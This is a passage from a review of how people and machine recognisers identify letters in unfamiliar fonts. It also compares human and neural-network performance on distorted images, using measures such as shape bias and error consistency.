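Novices in the 2006 study needed about 3,000 trials with a foreign alphabet, or a little over three hours at four seconds a trial, to identify its letters as well as fluent readers did. Most of the improvement comes early, and according to *Grouping in object recognition* it becomes very slow after 2,000 trials. Training did not lengthen the novices' memory span for random strings of the new characters, which was still as short as that of people seeing the characters for the first time.

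Suchow and Pelli's *Learning to detect and combine the features of an object* compares learning rates across experiments. Threshold contrast falls as a power of the number of trials, with an exponent of −0.11 for unfamiliar letters and −0.04 for familiar ones. Between the 10th trial and the 1,000th, it falls by about 40% for unfamiliar letters and 17% for familiar ones.

One experiment separated two steps that might be involved in recognising a letter: detecting its features and combining them. The researchers built letters from small striped patches, each placed at one of nine positions and tilted left or right, and gave each person an alphabet of eight. In some sessions a program detected the patches and the person only had to work out which letter they made. In others the person reported on each patch and the program worked out the letter. After 1,000 trials, efficiency was 15% when people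 did only the combining and 2.1% when they did only the detecting. Combining also improved four times as fast. An unfamiliar font of a reader's own alphabet is mostly made of edges and curves the reader has already seen many times, so if these results carry over to ordinary print, the reader only has to learn to combine them, which is the faster step to learn.

Unlike reading a new font, these trials only require the observer to match one shape to another, because the whole alphabet appears after each letter in the same font. Someone who didn't know that a certain leafy shape was an A could still click on it correctly. The 3,000 trials therefore measure how fast people learn to distinguish a fixed set of shapes in noise. They provide little evidence about how people recognise an A in a form they have never seen, which usually takes no practice.

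*Identification of typographically transformed words* reports that people who had trained on words in altered typography were better at identifying those same words later, even when the words formed a new visual pattern. Some of what they had learned was knowledge of particular words. Testing them on the training words would therefore overstate their skill at reading the typography, much as overlap between training and test data inflates a machine's score.

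### Adjusting to the style of a font

Ordinary text almost never changes font in the middle of a word. The psychologist Thomas Sanocki suspected that readers take advantage of this by adjusting to the font they are reading, an effect now called font tuning. In 1987 he showed people strings of letters, some of which contained a false letter with a part added or missing, and asked them to press a key to indicate whether every item was a real letter. Each string was in either one font or a mixture of two. According to Sanocki and Dyson, responses to the single-font strings were faster by more than 100 milliseconds in most cases.

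Speed in a task like this might reflect how quickly people decide rather than how quickly they perceive the letters, so in 1988 Sanocki flashed strings briefly, covered them with a masking pattern, and asked which of two letters had appeared at each position. People were more accurate when the font stayed the same within a string. Alternating the two fonts between strings also lowered accuracy, so people's adjustment to a font carries over from one string to the next.

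Gauthier, Wong and colleagues (2006), in *Font tuning associated with expertise in letter perception*, had people search for a target in a large array of letters or Chinese characters. With Roman letters, search was fastest when the whole array was in one font, slower when the font changed from row to row, and slowest when it changed within rows. English readers showed font tuning, or adjustment to a font, with Roman letters. Chinese readers showed it with Chinese characters, but people who could not read Chinese did not. The adjustment seems to require some knowledge of which differences between shapes are matters of style.

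So far, the evidence suggests that readers adjust to only some of the peculiarities a font's letters share, whereas Hofstadter's quirk-notes would suggest they pick up any of them. In a test with three-letter strings, Gauthier and colleagues found that expert readers tuned to aspect ratio, meaning the size of the parts that stick up or down, as in b and p, relative to the body of the letter. They did not tune to slant, or to whether the letters were solid or outlined. In 1991, Sanocki had found that letters with large bodies and unusually short projecting parts were harder to identify even when the font never changed. Lengthening those parts beyond the normal proportion made them more distinctive but did not improve accuracy.

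Walker's 2008 study, which used Bookman Bold and Palatino Italic, is the most relevant to everyday type. He showed people two strings of letters, one above the other, and asked whether either was a word. People answered faster when both strings were in the same font. Sanocki and Dyson point out that people also made slightly, though not significantly, more errors when the fonts matched, so they may have traded accuracy for speed. Sanocki and Dyson know of no convincing evidence of font tuning between ordinary text fonts of the same apparent size. When they overlaid four such fonts, the letters largely coincided, as Frutiger had found in 1979, so the fonts may differ too little for readers to need to adjust. *You read best what you read most* cites a finding by Klitz and colleagues that paragraphs in mixed fonts take longer to read.

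Mixing fonts can make the letters in a string more distinct, which would help the ideal observer. People do worse with mixed fonts, so they must rely on something besides the differences between letters. This affects how to compare people and machines fairly. A person who reads a page in a strange font has more information about the font than one who sees a single letter from it, and a recogniser given single letters from many fonts cannot adjust to any of them.

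### Which parts of a letter readers use

Researchers have traditionally studied which features matter by degrading letters until people confuse them, assuming that confusable letters share features. In 2008 Grainger, Rey and Dufau reviewed more than 70 studies of letter confusions and described the features that emerged as "mainly consisting of lines of different orientation and curvature". Sanocki and Dyson see little agreement on anything more definite, and some researchers have favoured global properties, such as the slenderness of a letter, over local ones. The confusions also depend on how the letters are degraded. In 1971 Bouma found different patterns of confusion for letters seen from far away and letters seen out of the corner of the eye.

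Daniel Fiset and colleagues tried a more direct method, known as Bubbles, in 2008. They separated the image of each letter into five bands, from coarse outline to fine detail, and asked people to name the letter from small random patches of each band. Chang and colleagues explain that Fiset's team set the number of patches to keep people at about 50% correct. If a part of the letter is important for recognising it, people will tend to be right more often when that part is visible. The ends of strokes were by far the most useful feature, and horizontal strokes came second for lower-case letters.

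Fiset's team suggested that stroke endings matter because they identify letters across most fonts. This is plausible, since the end of the right-hand stroke distinguishes an r from an n in nearly any text font. But the experiments used only Arial, so the claim about other fonts is an inference. Sanocki and Dyson accept it but warn that every letter appeared at the same place on the screen, which makes a part that no other letter has there, such as the tail of a p, more informative than it would be on a page. If stroke endings are as important as Fiset's results suggest, Shatter should be hard for people to read, because every cut through a letter creates endings that do not belong to it.

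### Help from the surrounding word

Readers usually see letters within words, and they identify a letter more accurately in a word than on its own or in a made-up string (the word superiority effect). Readers can also use words to learn how to interpret an odd letterform. Norris, Butterfield and colleagues (2006), in *Lexically guided retuning of letter perception*, designed a shape midway between N and H. One group saw it in strings such as REIG?, where only N makes a word, along with words that contained a normal H. Another group saw it in strings such as WEIG?, where only H makes a word, along with words that contained a normal N. Both groups then classified a series of shapes running from N to H, and the first group called more of them N. A few familiar words can therefore shift the boundary readers draw between two letters, which probably helps them when they start a book in a difficult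 font.

Context cannot fully replace the letters. Pelli, Farell and Moore, in *The remarkable inefficiency of word recognition* (2003), measured thresholds for common words in noise. Efficiency was inversely proportional to word length, whether the word came from a set of five or of thousands. The ideal observer needs the same total energy for a long word as for a short one, because it adds up the faint evidence from all the letters. People need total energy in proportion to the number of letters, so each letter has to be about as visible in a five-letter word as in a three-letter word. Even with the five most common three-letter words, people could not read a word unless they could identify its letters separately. Efficiency for a short word is about 1%, which means that people need about ten times as much contrast as the ideal observer.

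### Type that competent readers misread

Fluent readers can misread some letterforms even in perfect print. In Fraktur, the blackletter used in many German books until the 1940s, the long s differs from f mainly in the crossbar, and the capital A can look like a U to anyone used to roman type. The noise experiments don't measure how often people make such mistakes. Pelli's list of fonts includes no blackletter, and a person who mistook a Fraktur A for a U could still pick the matching shape from the display and be marked correct. A proper measurement would ask people which roman letter each shape represents, without showing them the font's alphabet first.

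Milder departures from ordinary type may have very little effect on performance. In *Font Matters*, 30 men did a letter cancellation task in three kinds of font. They took 161.5 seconds on average with a serif font, 170.9 with a sans serif and 171.2 with a script. They were only 6% slower with the script than with the serif font, and about as fast as with the sans serif, a style that most people read every day. Accuracy in a memory task did not differ significantly between the fonts.

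### From human performance to its mechanism

Pelli, Palomares and Majaj (2004) wrote that vision research could "barely begin to answer" the question "How do I recognize the letter A?" In 2006, Pelli's team argued that if people compared whole images with stored templates, their efficiency should be close to 100%. Since it is nearer 10%, the team concluded that people detect separate features. It also concluded that identifying a letter at threshold takes about seven features, however complex the letter.

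Suchow and Pelli's experiments support part of this account. People who had to detect and combine features in separate sessions did as well as people under no such restriction, which suggests that they normally take two steps. But when the researchers restricted the ideal observer to the same two steps, its efficiency fell by only about half, so the two steps alone cannot explain why human efficiency is so low. Suchow and Pelli had expected them to, and now suspect a limit on how many features a person can combine.

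Sanocki and Dyson prefer an account in which the reader represents a letter's parts and the relations between them, with settings that can change to suit the font. This would explain font tuning, which a fixed list of independent features does not. The pattern of people's mistakes cannot settle which account is right, because a small network built by Chang and colleagues made confusions that correlated with those of human readers.

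## Recognisers tested on fonts and symbols left out of training

The maker of a recogniser can decide exactly which fonts it is trained on, whereas nobody can list every font a human reader has met. A held-out-font test relies on this control. The tester collects fonts, assigns each one to training or testing, and trains the recogniser on text rendered in the training fonts. The tester then freezes the program and counts its errors on text in the test fonts. A careful tester also sets aside a third group of fonts for deciding when to stop training, because stopping when the program does best on the test fonts would let those fonts influence the result.

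### How new a held-out font is

The difficulty of the test depends heavily on how the tester divides the fonts. Suppose a collection contains 20 families, each in regular, bold and italic, and the tester picks 40 of the 60 fonts at random for training. About 90% of the test fonts will then have at least one member of their own family in the training set. A recogniser trained on a family's regular weight needs little more than tolerance of thicker strokes to read the bold. Placing each family entirely in the training set or the test set makes the test harder, though text fonts from different families still look quite similar. A decorative font whose A has no bar, or has strokes made of leaves, differs much more from anything in an ordinary training set. An average score over all the test fonts can hide these differences in difficulty.

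Most of these tests report a character error rate, which is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn the program's output into the true text, divided by the number of characters in the true text. If the true line is "a modern font" and the program outputs "a modem font", the output can be corrected by replacing the last m with an r and inserting an n. The true line has 13 characters, including spaces, so the rate is 2/13, or 15.4%. The word error rate is 1/3, because one of the three words is wrong. A rate can exceed 100%, since a program that reads a single i as three l's has made three errors on one character.

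The error rate also depends on whether it is averaged across lines or calculated from all characters together. If a recogniser makes two errors in a line of 10 characters and two in a line of 40, the line rates are 20% and 5%, which average 12.5%, but the rate over all 50 characters is 8%.

### Twenty fonts in 1991

*Letter Recognition Using Holland-Style Adaptive Classifiers* (Frey and Slate, 1991) was an early machine-learning study with a wide range of fonts, but it held none of them out for testing. Frey and Slate randomly stretched and warped capital letters from 20 fonts, including script, italic and Gothic styles, to make 20,000 different images. They reduced each image to 16 whole numbers from 0 to 15, such as the letter's width, its count of dark points and the average number of edges in a left-to-right scan. Their program learned rules that identified an image as a particular letter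 when certain of these numbers were close to given values. They trained it on 16,000 images and tested it on the other 4,000.

*Letter Image Recognition Data*, the notes that Slate (1991) supplied with the images, reports a best accuracy of a little over 80%. No images of different letters in the collection had the same 16 values, so those numbers were in principle enough to tell the letters apart without error.

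With 20 fonts and 26 letters there are 520 letterforms, so the training set held about 31 distorted copies of each one, and a test image was a new distortion of a familiar letterform. In a reply, Fogarty replaced the rules with a program that stored 1,600 of the images, about three per letterform, and gave each test image the label of the most similar stored image. Its accuracy averaged 82.57% over ten runs. Evidently, a program can match the best rules on this test by comparing each letter with a few others from the same font. That method does not help it read a font it has never stored.

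### Matching letterforms instead of classifying them

A conventional recogniser learns during training what each letter looks like and cannot revise that afterwards. Zhang, Gupta and Zisserman (2020), in *Adaptive Text Recognition through Visual Matching*, built a program that instead compares the text with samples. It takes two images, the line to be read and a strip of sample letterforms in a known order. A network converts both images into lists of 256 numbers, one list for every two pixels of width. The program then compares every list u from the strip with every list v from the line:

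similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The similarity is 1 when the two lists are proportional and lower otherwise. Where a sample letter appears in the line, the similarities form a block of high values. Some blocks are ambiguous (a v resembles half of a w, for example), so a second network uses the widths and positions of the samples to choose between them. Finally, the program adds up the scores across each sample's width and picks the best sample at each place in the line. In effect, it identifies a letter by its position in the strip, so in an alphabetical strip it reads the fifth sample as an e. To make it read Greek, a user only has to replace the strip with one of Greek letters.

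The recogniser needed more than shape comparison. When the researchers removed everything after the first comparison, the character error rate rose from 9.4% to 49.0%.

Zhang and colleagues sorted fonts by name for their test, FontSynth. They trained on 50 fonts for each of the words "regular", "bold", "light" and "italic", and tested on 251 fonts with none of these words in their names. Sorting by name does not keep font families together, so a plain font could be in the test set while its bold version was in the training set. However, a separate font classifier placed the training fonts in tight clusters and scattered the test fonts widely, which suggests that most test fonts looked different from the training fonts.

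The four conventional recognisers in the comparison included a rebuilt version of Tesseract, a widely used program for reading documents. Tesseract's own training software had given an error rate of 33.5% on the test fonts, so the researchers trained its network in the same way as the others. These are the character error rates on the 251 fonts, in per cent:

| Recogniser | 50 regular fonts | 100 (bold added) | 150 (light added) | 200 (italic added) | 200 and foreign characters |
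|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, range of four | 16.2–19.2 | 11.5–12.7 | 10.4–11.5 | 9.1–10.5 | – |
| Matching, samples from random training fonts | 11.0 | 9.3 | 9.1 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| Matching, samples from the closest training font | 9.8 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| Matching, samples from the test font | 9.4 | 8.3 | 8.1 | 5.6 | 3.5 |

In the bottom row, the program had a labelled alphabet in the font it was reading. Like the observers in the noise experiments, it could succeed without having to recognise an odd shape as an A. The rows above are a fairer comparison because the samples came from a training font, chosen at random or by how decisively its letters matched the line, so the program had to match two different drawings of the same letter. With 200 training fonts and the closest samples, its error rate was 7.2%, still lower than that of the best conventional recogniser. Its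 word error rate was only slightly lower, at 21.8% against 23.6%, probably because the best conventional recogniser had learned more about which letters follow one another in English.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their program does not depend on extra information from the new font. That is nearly true with 50 training fonts, where samples from the test font lowered the error only from 9.8% to 9.4%. But the samples removed about a fifth of the errors with 200 training fonts, and a third with the foreign characters. Matching across fonts also fails when a letter has different basic shapes in the two fonts. In one example, the test font had a capital Q where the sample font had a lower-case q, and the program matched the Q to an o.

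The foreign characters in the last column came from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The researchers assigned them to English letters at random and used them as if they were fonts. Training on them would not help a conventional recogniser, which would have to learn that an A can look like anything. But it gave the matching program practice at comparing shapes, and the error with samples from the test font fell from 5.6% to 3.5%. The program then read English sentences written in characters from 20 further alphabets with a character error rate of 7.9%. Adding a language model, which favours likely sequences of English letters, reduced this to 1.8%, which means that much of the final accuracy came from knowledge of English.

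Results on scanned historical books were mixed. The conventional recognisers usually misread the long s as an f. Even so, without a language model the matching program got 14.9% of the English words wrong, compared with 12.9% for the best conventional recogniser. With a language model, the matching program did better, with 8.0% of words wrong compared with 11.4%.

### Labels supplied with the question

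In-context learning is the ability of large language models to adapt to a few worked examples given with a question, without further training. *Classifying the Unknown* (Simon, Mocaer and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to letterforms with a network called Rosetta, which receives an image of some text, its transcription, and a second image in the same font to read.

Before the network sees the transcription, a program replaces each character with a number giving its order of first appearance. If the sample text is "banana", then b becomes 0, a becomes 1 and n becomes 2. If a second image shows "nab", the correct answer is 2, 1, 0, which the program turns back into letters. With "cabana" as the sample, b would be 2 and n 3. No shape has a permanent label, so the network can only do well by finding the same shape in the sample. For a symbol that is not in the sample, the correct answer is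 an "out of context" mark.

Simon and colleagues trained Rosetta on strings of lower-case letters in 4,000 fonts, many of them cursive or decorative. The strings were random so that Rosetta couldn't learn which letters tend to follow others. The researchers also varied how many of the necessary letters the sample contained, from none to all. For comparison, they trained a conventional recogniser of similar size on the same fonts, with fixed labels and no samples.

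The first test used English words in 470 fonts outside the training set. When the sample contained every letter needed, Rosetta's mean character error rate was 6.54%, against 13.56% for the conventional recogniser. Both read at least half of the images perfectly, so the difference came from a minority of hard ones. When the images were ranked from lowest to highest error, the rate at the 80th percentile was 7.69% for Rosetta and 25% for the conventional recogniser.

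The second test used 100 fonts that replace letters with abstract symbols, and the third used words and proverbs in Japanese, Chinese, Greek, Russian, Spanish and French, in nine fonts per language. In all three tests the token error rate stayed below 10%, whatever the sample contained. This measure counts "out of context" as correct when the symbol is missing, so it cannot be compared with the character error rates of the first test, where the same answer counts as an error.

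Rosetta did about equally well on letters and on abstract symbols, which limits what the first test can show. A person needs a key for a symbol that stands for A but can usually read an unfamiliar A without one, whereas Rosetta needs a key for both. Its training treats "missing" as the correct answer whenever the sample contains no A, even if the A to be read is in Arial. Rosetta can therefore learn a new symbol quickly, but it has no permanent letter categories to extend. It also read only computer-made images, and Simon and colleagues leave damaged or scanned text to later work.

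### Artistic lettering

Designers of posters and signs often draw letters for a single use, so artistic lettering is a source of letterforms that belong to no font. *Confidence-Aware Ensemble and Long-Word Refinement for Artistic Text Recognition* (2026) describes WordArt-V1.5, a collection of 12,000 word images from sources such as greeting cards, book covers and billboards. Its official measure ignores case and symbols and counts a word as correct only if every character is right. If errors were independent across letters, a program would need to identify 98.3% of letters to get 90% of six-letter words right.

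The best published result on the earlier WordArt test set of 1,511 images appears to be from *Advancing WordArt-Oriented Scene Text Recognition* (Ye, Du and colleagues, 2026). Their recogniser, WATERec, keeps each image's proportions instead of resizing every image to the same rectangle. They trained it on 3.2 million real word images and two million artificial ones. It read 90.40% of the WordArt words correctly, compared with an average of 97.01% on six standard sets of photographed signs and other everyday text. SVTRv2, a 2025 recogniser, reached 86.56% on WordArt when they retrained it on the real images, and 88.68% when they added the artificial ones. The best vision-language model they tested scored 81.54%.

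The measured gap between artistic and ordinary text depends heavily on what counts as ordinary. On the artistic part of another collection, Union14M, WATERec scored 84.11%, and a variant of SVTRv2 with the same training data scored 84.67%. Artistic lettering therefore seems to produce three to five times as many errors as the six standard sets. But WATERec scored only 85.60% on the part of Union14M that represents text in general, so the artistic words were barely harder than the rest of that collection.

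These figures also reflect several difficulties at once. The words may curve, run vertically or merge with a picture, and a program may fail to find the letters. The training data included real artistic lettering from the same collection. Ye and colleagues removed training images that duplicated test images, but a training poster and a test poster could still share a font.

A recogniser can also compensate for letters it cannot read by guessing a familiar word. *Out-of-Vocabulary Challenge Report* (Garcia-Bordils, Mafla and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which recognisers were 15.3 to 22.5 percentage points less accurate on words absent from their training data than on words in it. A test that combined unfamiliar lettering with unfamiliar words would separate letter reading from word guessing better than posters do, since posters mostly carry common words.

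### From handwriting to print

A larger change is to train a network only on handwriting, usually the small images of handwritten digits in MNIST, and test it on print. There is little reliable evidence on how well networks make this transfer. Anderson claims in the preprint *Diagnostic Benchmarks for Invariant Learning Dynamics* (2025, revised February 2026) that a network called Eidos, trained only on MNIST, read 81.67% of digits in 30 printed fonts.

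The methods give little reason for confidence in the 81.67% figure. The preprint describes a first test on four fonts and a full set of 25, but gives the result for 30. Almost all the scores for single fonts are multiples of 10%, as they would be if each font supplied one image of each digit. If so, 81.67% is 245 correct answers out of 300. Anderson also measured performance on the fonts after every pass through the training data, so choosing which pass to report could have raised the score.

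Anderson attributes the transfer to the design of the network, which supposedly captures the form of a digit. Supporting this would require giving an ordinary network the same test, and the preprint reports no such comparison. The scores also do not fit the explanation that only highly stylised fonts caused trouble. The network scored 70% on standard Arial, one of the plainest fonts in use, and 80% on the decorative Algerian. At most, the experiment suggests that some of what a network learns from handwritten digits carries over to print.

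### Too few fonts or the wrong representation

A recogniser may fail on new fonts because it was trained on too few, or because it represents letters in a way that no practical number of training fonts would correct. If it was trained on too few fonts, adding more should keep reducing errors, and recognisers of different designs should reach similar error rates. If the problem is how it represents letters, errors should level off as fonts are added, and changing the design should reduce them even with the same training fonts.

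FontSynth gives some support to both explanations. Averaged over the four conventional recognisers, the error rate fell from 17.4% with 50 fonts to 12.3% with 100 and 10.1% with 200. The first doubling removed 29% of the errors and the second 18%. The matching program did better than these recognisers with every training set, even when its samples came from a font other than the test font. It also improved with more fonts, but unevenly. When it had samples from the test font, adding 50 light fonts lowered its error rate by only 0.2 percentage points, while adding 50 italic fonts lowered it by 2.5. Each step added a new style as well as 50 more fonts, so the test cannot separate the effect of number from that of variety, though the uneven gains suggest that variety matters more.

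*Hippocampus-heuristic Character Recognition Network for Zero-shot Learning in Chinese Character Recognition* (Wang, Huang and Luo, 2021) shows that different program designs performed more alike as the number of training fonts increased. The study compared programs that treat each Chinese character as a whole with programs that use its components, a few hundred of which make up the entire script. The programs were tested on 800 characters in 30 fonts. They were trained on 2,955 other characters in those 30 fonts, and on the 800 test characters only in 1 to 22 additional fonts. The test therefore measured whether the programs could recognise a character in a font they had been trained on only with other characters.

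With one extra font, the better of the two whole-character programs scored 23.4%. A program that breaks characters into components scored 80.7%, and Wang and colleagues' own, which also compares each character with a reference copy in a standard font, scored 94.4%. With 22 extra fonts, the three scored 95.4%, 96.2% and 96.9%. The whole-character program therefore needed some 20 more fonts to match what Wang and colleagues' program scored with one, but by then it had almost caught up with the other two. The component-based programs did better with one extra font because their training had already covered most parts of the test characters in the test fonts.

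The accuracies of different designs did not converge in the same way on artistic lettering. Ye and colleagues made two million artificial images, half with 11,250 artistic fonts and half with an image generator. Adding all of them to the real data raised accuracy on the artistic part of Union14M by between 2.3 and 5.1 points for each of the four recognisers they tested. The gap between the best and the worst narrowed only slightly, from 8.6 points to 7.6. In a separate experiment without the artificial images, they let WATERec divide each image into up to 512 patches instead of 256. Its accuracy on the artistic words rose from 80.56% to 83.22%, exactly the same gain as they got by adding a million images in the artistic fonts.

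Adding more artificial training images did little by itself. A million from SynthTIGER, an older program that renders mostly regular text, left accuracy on WordArt unchanged at 88.55%, while a million in the artistic fonts raised it to 89.81%. The artistic images also had more varied layouts, so the fonts may not account for the whole gain. Ye and colleagues report that the benefit of artificial data stops after two million images, because accuracy was 90.40% with two million and 90.07% with three million. That difference is five words out of 1,511, which could easily be chance. The third million also used the same set of fonts and the same image generator, so the result does not show whether more styles would help.

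For text fonts, lack of variety in training probably causes many of the errors, and a better representation mainly reduces the number of training fonts a recogniser needs. For artistic lettering, most of the errors remained even after thousands of fonts were added, and the recogniser's design still mattered. Some of those errors may be unavoidable, since Ye and colleagues found that most of WATERec's remaining mistakes involved ambiguous words, and they considered some of its answers reasonable. People reading the same images would presumably disagree with some of the official labels too, so human scores would be a better benchmark than 100% for judging how much recognisers can still improve.

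## People and networks compared on distorted images

The most systematic comparisons of people and machines use pictures of objects rather than letters. Most of the networks in these studies learned from ImageNet, about 1.3 million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Researchers then changed the pictures in ways that closely resemble changes in print. Noise and blur remove information, as bad printing does, while a sketch or painting shows a familiar thing in a new style, much as a new font shows a familiar letter.

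### Training on one distortion, testing on another

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) distorted photographs in twelve ways, including blur, low contrast, rotation and random noise. Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second, then a masking pattern for the same length of time, and clicked on one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair, so guessing would score 6.25%. The researchers kept the display short to limit feedback in the brain, because the networks pass information in one direction only. Most experiments had five or six participants, and there were 82,880 trials in total.

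Three networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs classified images with the same distortions. They matched people when only the colours changed. People were slightly better at low contrast and much better with noise, blur and rotation. The networks also tended to repeat a few wrong answers. Under strong noise, one network, ResNet-152, answered "bottle" almost every time, whereas people spread their guesses fairly evenly over the 16 categories.

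The researchers then trained new networks on distorted images. Each network beat people by a wide margin on the distortion it was trained on, so networks of this design can handle noisy images, but the skill did not transfer to other distortions. For example, uniform noise makes every point of an image lighter or darker by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise turns random points black or white. The two look much alike to people, yet a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other.

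Training on more distortions did not solve the problem. Two networks learned eight kinds of image well, but each was trained without one of the two types of noise. They scored 11 to 14% on the missing type, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on it. Larger training sets did help letter recognisers, reducing their errors on new fonts in the FontSynth test, perhaps because fonts have more in common with one another than distortions do.

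Geirhos and colleagues point out that people cannot have met many of these exact distortions before, so broad generalisation must be possible for some visual system. But people have seen plenty of rain, snow and dim light, and it is unknown how much that helped them. The study had no human scores for salt-and-pepper noise, only an informal impression that people find it about as hard as uniform noise.

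### Texture against shape

The networks may have relied on fine surface detail, which noise destroys before it hides an outline. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether surface texture or outline decides how an image is classified. CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, apply the same small detectors all over an image. The researchers used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used only source pictures that all four networks had classified correctly, and told the human participants that there was no right or wrong answer.

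Shape bias is the share of answers that match an image's shape, out of all answers that match either its shape or its texture. If a network is shown images with the shape of a cat and the texture of an elephant, and answers "cat" 20 times, "elephant" 60 times and something else 20 times, its shape bias is 20/80, or 25%. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks ranged from 17.2% for VGG-16 to 42.9% for AlexNet, with 22.1% for ResNet-50. These figures measure preference rather than accuracy, because the calculation drops all other answers and many of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

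To test whether the networks' preference for texture came from their design or their training data, the researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. In the new set, called Stylized-ImageNet, texture no longer predicts the category, but most outlines survive. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81%. Since the network's design had not changed, the original preference for texture must have come from the photographs.

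Networks can evidently classify ordinary ImageNet photographs without much knowledge of shape. Networks that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct category among their five best guesses for 70% of ordinary photographs, but for only 10% of the repainted ones. Training on repainted images also prepared networks better for other kinds of picture. By the same five-guess measure, a ResNet-50 trained on repainted images scored 82.6% on ordinary photographs, while one trained on ordinary photographs scored 16.4% on repainted images. The network trained on repainted images also coped better with every distortion except blur, although its training had included none of them.

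A decorative A made of leaves creates the same conflict in print. A reader identifies the letter, but a rule based on texture would classify it as a leaf.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

Texture is a shortcut that works for ImageNet but often fails elsewhere. A network can adopt a shortcut when its training data are underspecified, meaning that several rules fit the data equally well. For example, two rules for the letter A fit equally well when the letter had a bar in every training font.

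Suppose a program learns to tell E from F using E's taken only from posters, where the strokes are thick, and F's taken only from letterheads, where they are thin. It could learn to check for a bar at the foot of the letter, or to classify thick letters as E and thin ones as F. Either rule would make no errors on letters from these sources. In a book where half the E's and half the F's are bold, the bar rule would still make no errors, but the thickness rule would be right only half the time. A single thin E would show which rule the program had learned, just as the cat with elephant skin showed that the networks relied on texture.

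As with the letter A, neither the training data nor the bound of Ben-David and colleagues favours the better rule. A learner might well find the thickness rule first, because it can measure thickness on any small piece of a stroke, whereas the bar rule depends on where in the letter a stroke lies. The makers can remove the ambiguity by adding thin E's and thick F's to the training data, which is in effect what repainting did for ImageNet. But they have to notice the ambiguity first, and a large collection of images may contain many that nobody has noticed.

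The rule a network learns depends on its training goal as well as its data. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied the goal while keeping the network's design and training photographs fixed. The goals ranged from only predicting an image's label to only learning which images are likely to occur. On all six comparisons with people, including shape bias, a mixture of the two came closest to human behaviour, often one near the middle of the range. However, a high shape bias does not prove that a network grasps form as people do. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite work by Wolff and others in which blurring a network's input reproduced part of the shape bias that had been credited to learning which images are likely.

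### Larger training sets

By 2021, some networks had learned from hundreds of times as many images as ImageNet contains. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 networks on 17 sets of altered pictures. Twelve sets used distortions from the 2018 study, many at several strengths. The other five contained sketches, outlines, silhouettes, pictures with conflicting shape and texture, and pictures restyled to look like paintings. Ninety people completed 85,120 trials, again with a fifth of a second per image. This time several people saw the same images, so the researchers could compare errors on individual images as well as averages.

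The size of the training set had the largest effect on accuracy. Networks of standard design improved greatly when trained on 14 million to 940 million images. A vision transformer, a design that cuts an image into patches and learns which ones to relate to each other, exceeded average human accuracy over the 17 sets after training on 14 million images. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million, beat people by a large margin. Geirhos and colleagues note that people might have scored higher with more time, and it is disputed whether the time limit makes the comparison fair.

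The study also weakened the evidence for a link between shape bias and robustness. Adversarial training, which uses images with tiny changes chosen to mislead the network, gave networks a stronger shape bias than nearly all the others but made them more vulnerable to random distortions. Rotating the images by 90 degrees lowered their accuracy by 50%. Training on repainted images had increased both shape bias and robustness, but the gain in robustness may have had a cause other than shape bias.

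### Whether two observers fail on the same images

Two observers with the same accuracy may fail on the same images or on quite different ones. Error consistency measures this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is what that share would be if their errors were unrelated.

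Suppose two observers each classify 80 of 100 images correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the expected agreement is 0.68. If they are actually both right on 72 images and both wrong on 12, the observed agreement is 0.84, and κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. If they failed on exactly the same 20 images, κ would be 1. If they never failed on the same image, the observed agreement would be 0.60 and κ would be −0.25.

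Two observers can have the same accuracy but use different strategies. One might fail on every letter with thin strokes, and the other on every slanted letter. If each kind makes up a fifth of the test, both score 80%, but only the first could read a page set entirely in italics.

On the sketches, nearly all the networks in the 2021 study failed on much the same pictures, whatever their design, and these were not the pictures that people failed on. A few networks with very large training sets made more human-like errors. One was CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million web images and their captions. Across all 17 sets, however, the networks' errors still matched people's much less closely than people's errors matched each other's. Noisy Student also had a large training set and was very accurate, but its errors matched people's poorly.

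Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks of very different designs fail on the same sketches because they learn the same shortcuts from the same training photographs. If so, two networks of the same design trained on different data, such as ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet, should agree less than two networks of different designs trained on the same data. They report evidence for this prediction.

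On twelve of the sets, more accurate networks were no more consistent with people. On the other five (sketches, silhouettes, outlines, conflicting cues and blur), accuracy predicted error consistency almost perfectly. Part of that relationship may be arithmetic, because a difference in accuracy limits how high κ can be. If a person scores 90% and a network 60%, they must disagree on at least 30% of the images, and κ cannot exceed 0.29. If the network improves to 80%, the limit rises to 0.62. People were more accurate than the networks on these five sets, so any improvement in a network's accuracy also raised the limit on κ.

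Chang Ortega and colleagues report a κ of about 0.39 for agreement between people on distorted images of this kind. This is a more sensible target for a network than perfect agreement, a κ of 1.

### Matched difficulty and one-way errors

Agreement is meaningless on images so degraded that everyone is guessing. The settings of different distortions also have no common scale, since nobody can say what amount of blur equals a given loss of contrast. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the 2021 data with a scale based on human performance. They took people's accuracy p under each condition, converted it to a logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out values near 0 and 100%, and calculated

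score = (mean logit for distorted images − mean logit for undistorted images) / standard deviation for undistorted images

If typical accuracy were 95% on undistorted images and 70% under some blur, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the score would be (0.85 − 2.94) / 0.5, or about −4.2. The scores fell into four groups: undistorted and barely distorted images, moderate distortions, severe distortions, and images on which people performed at chance.

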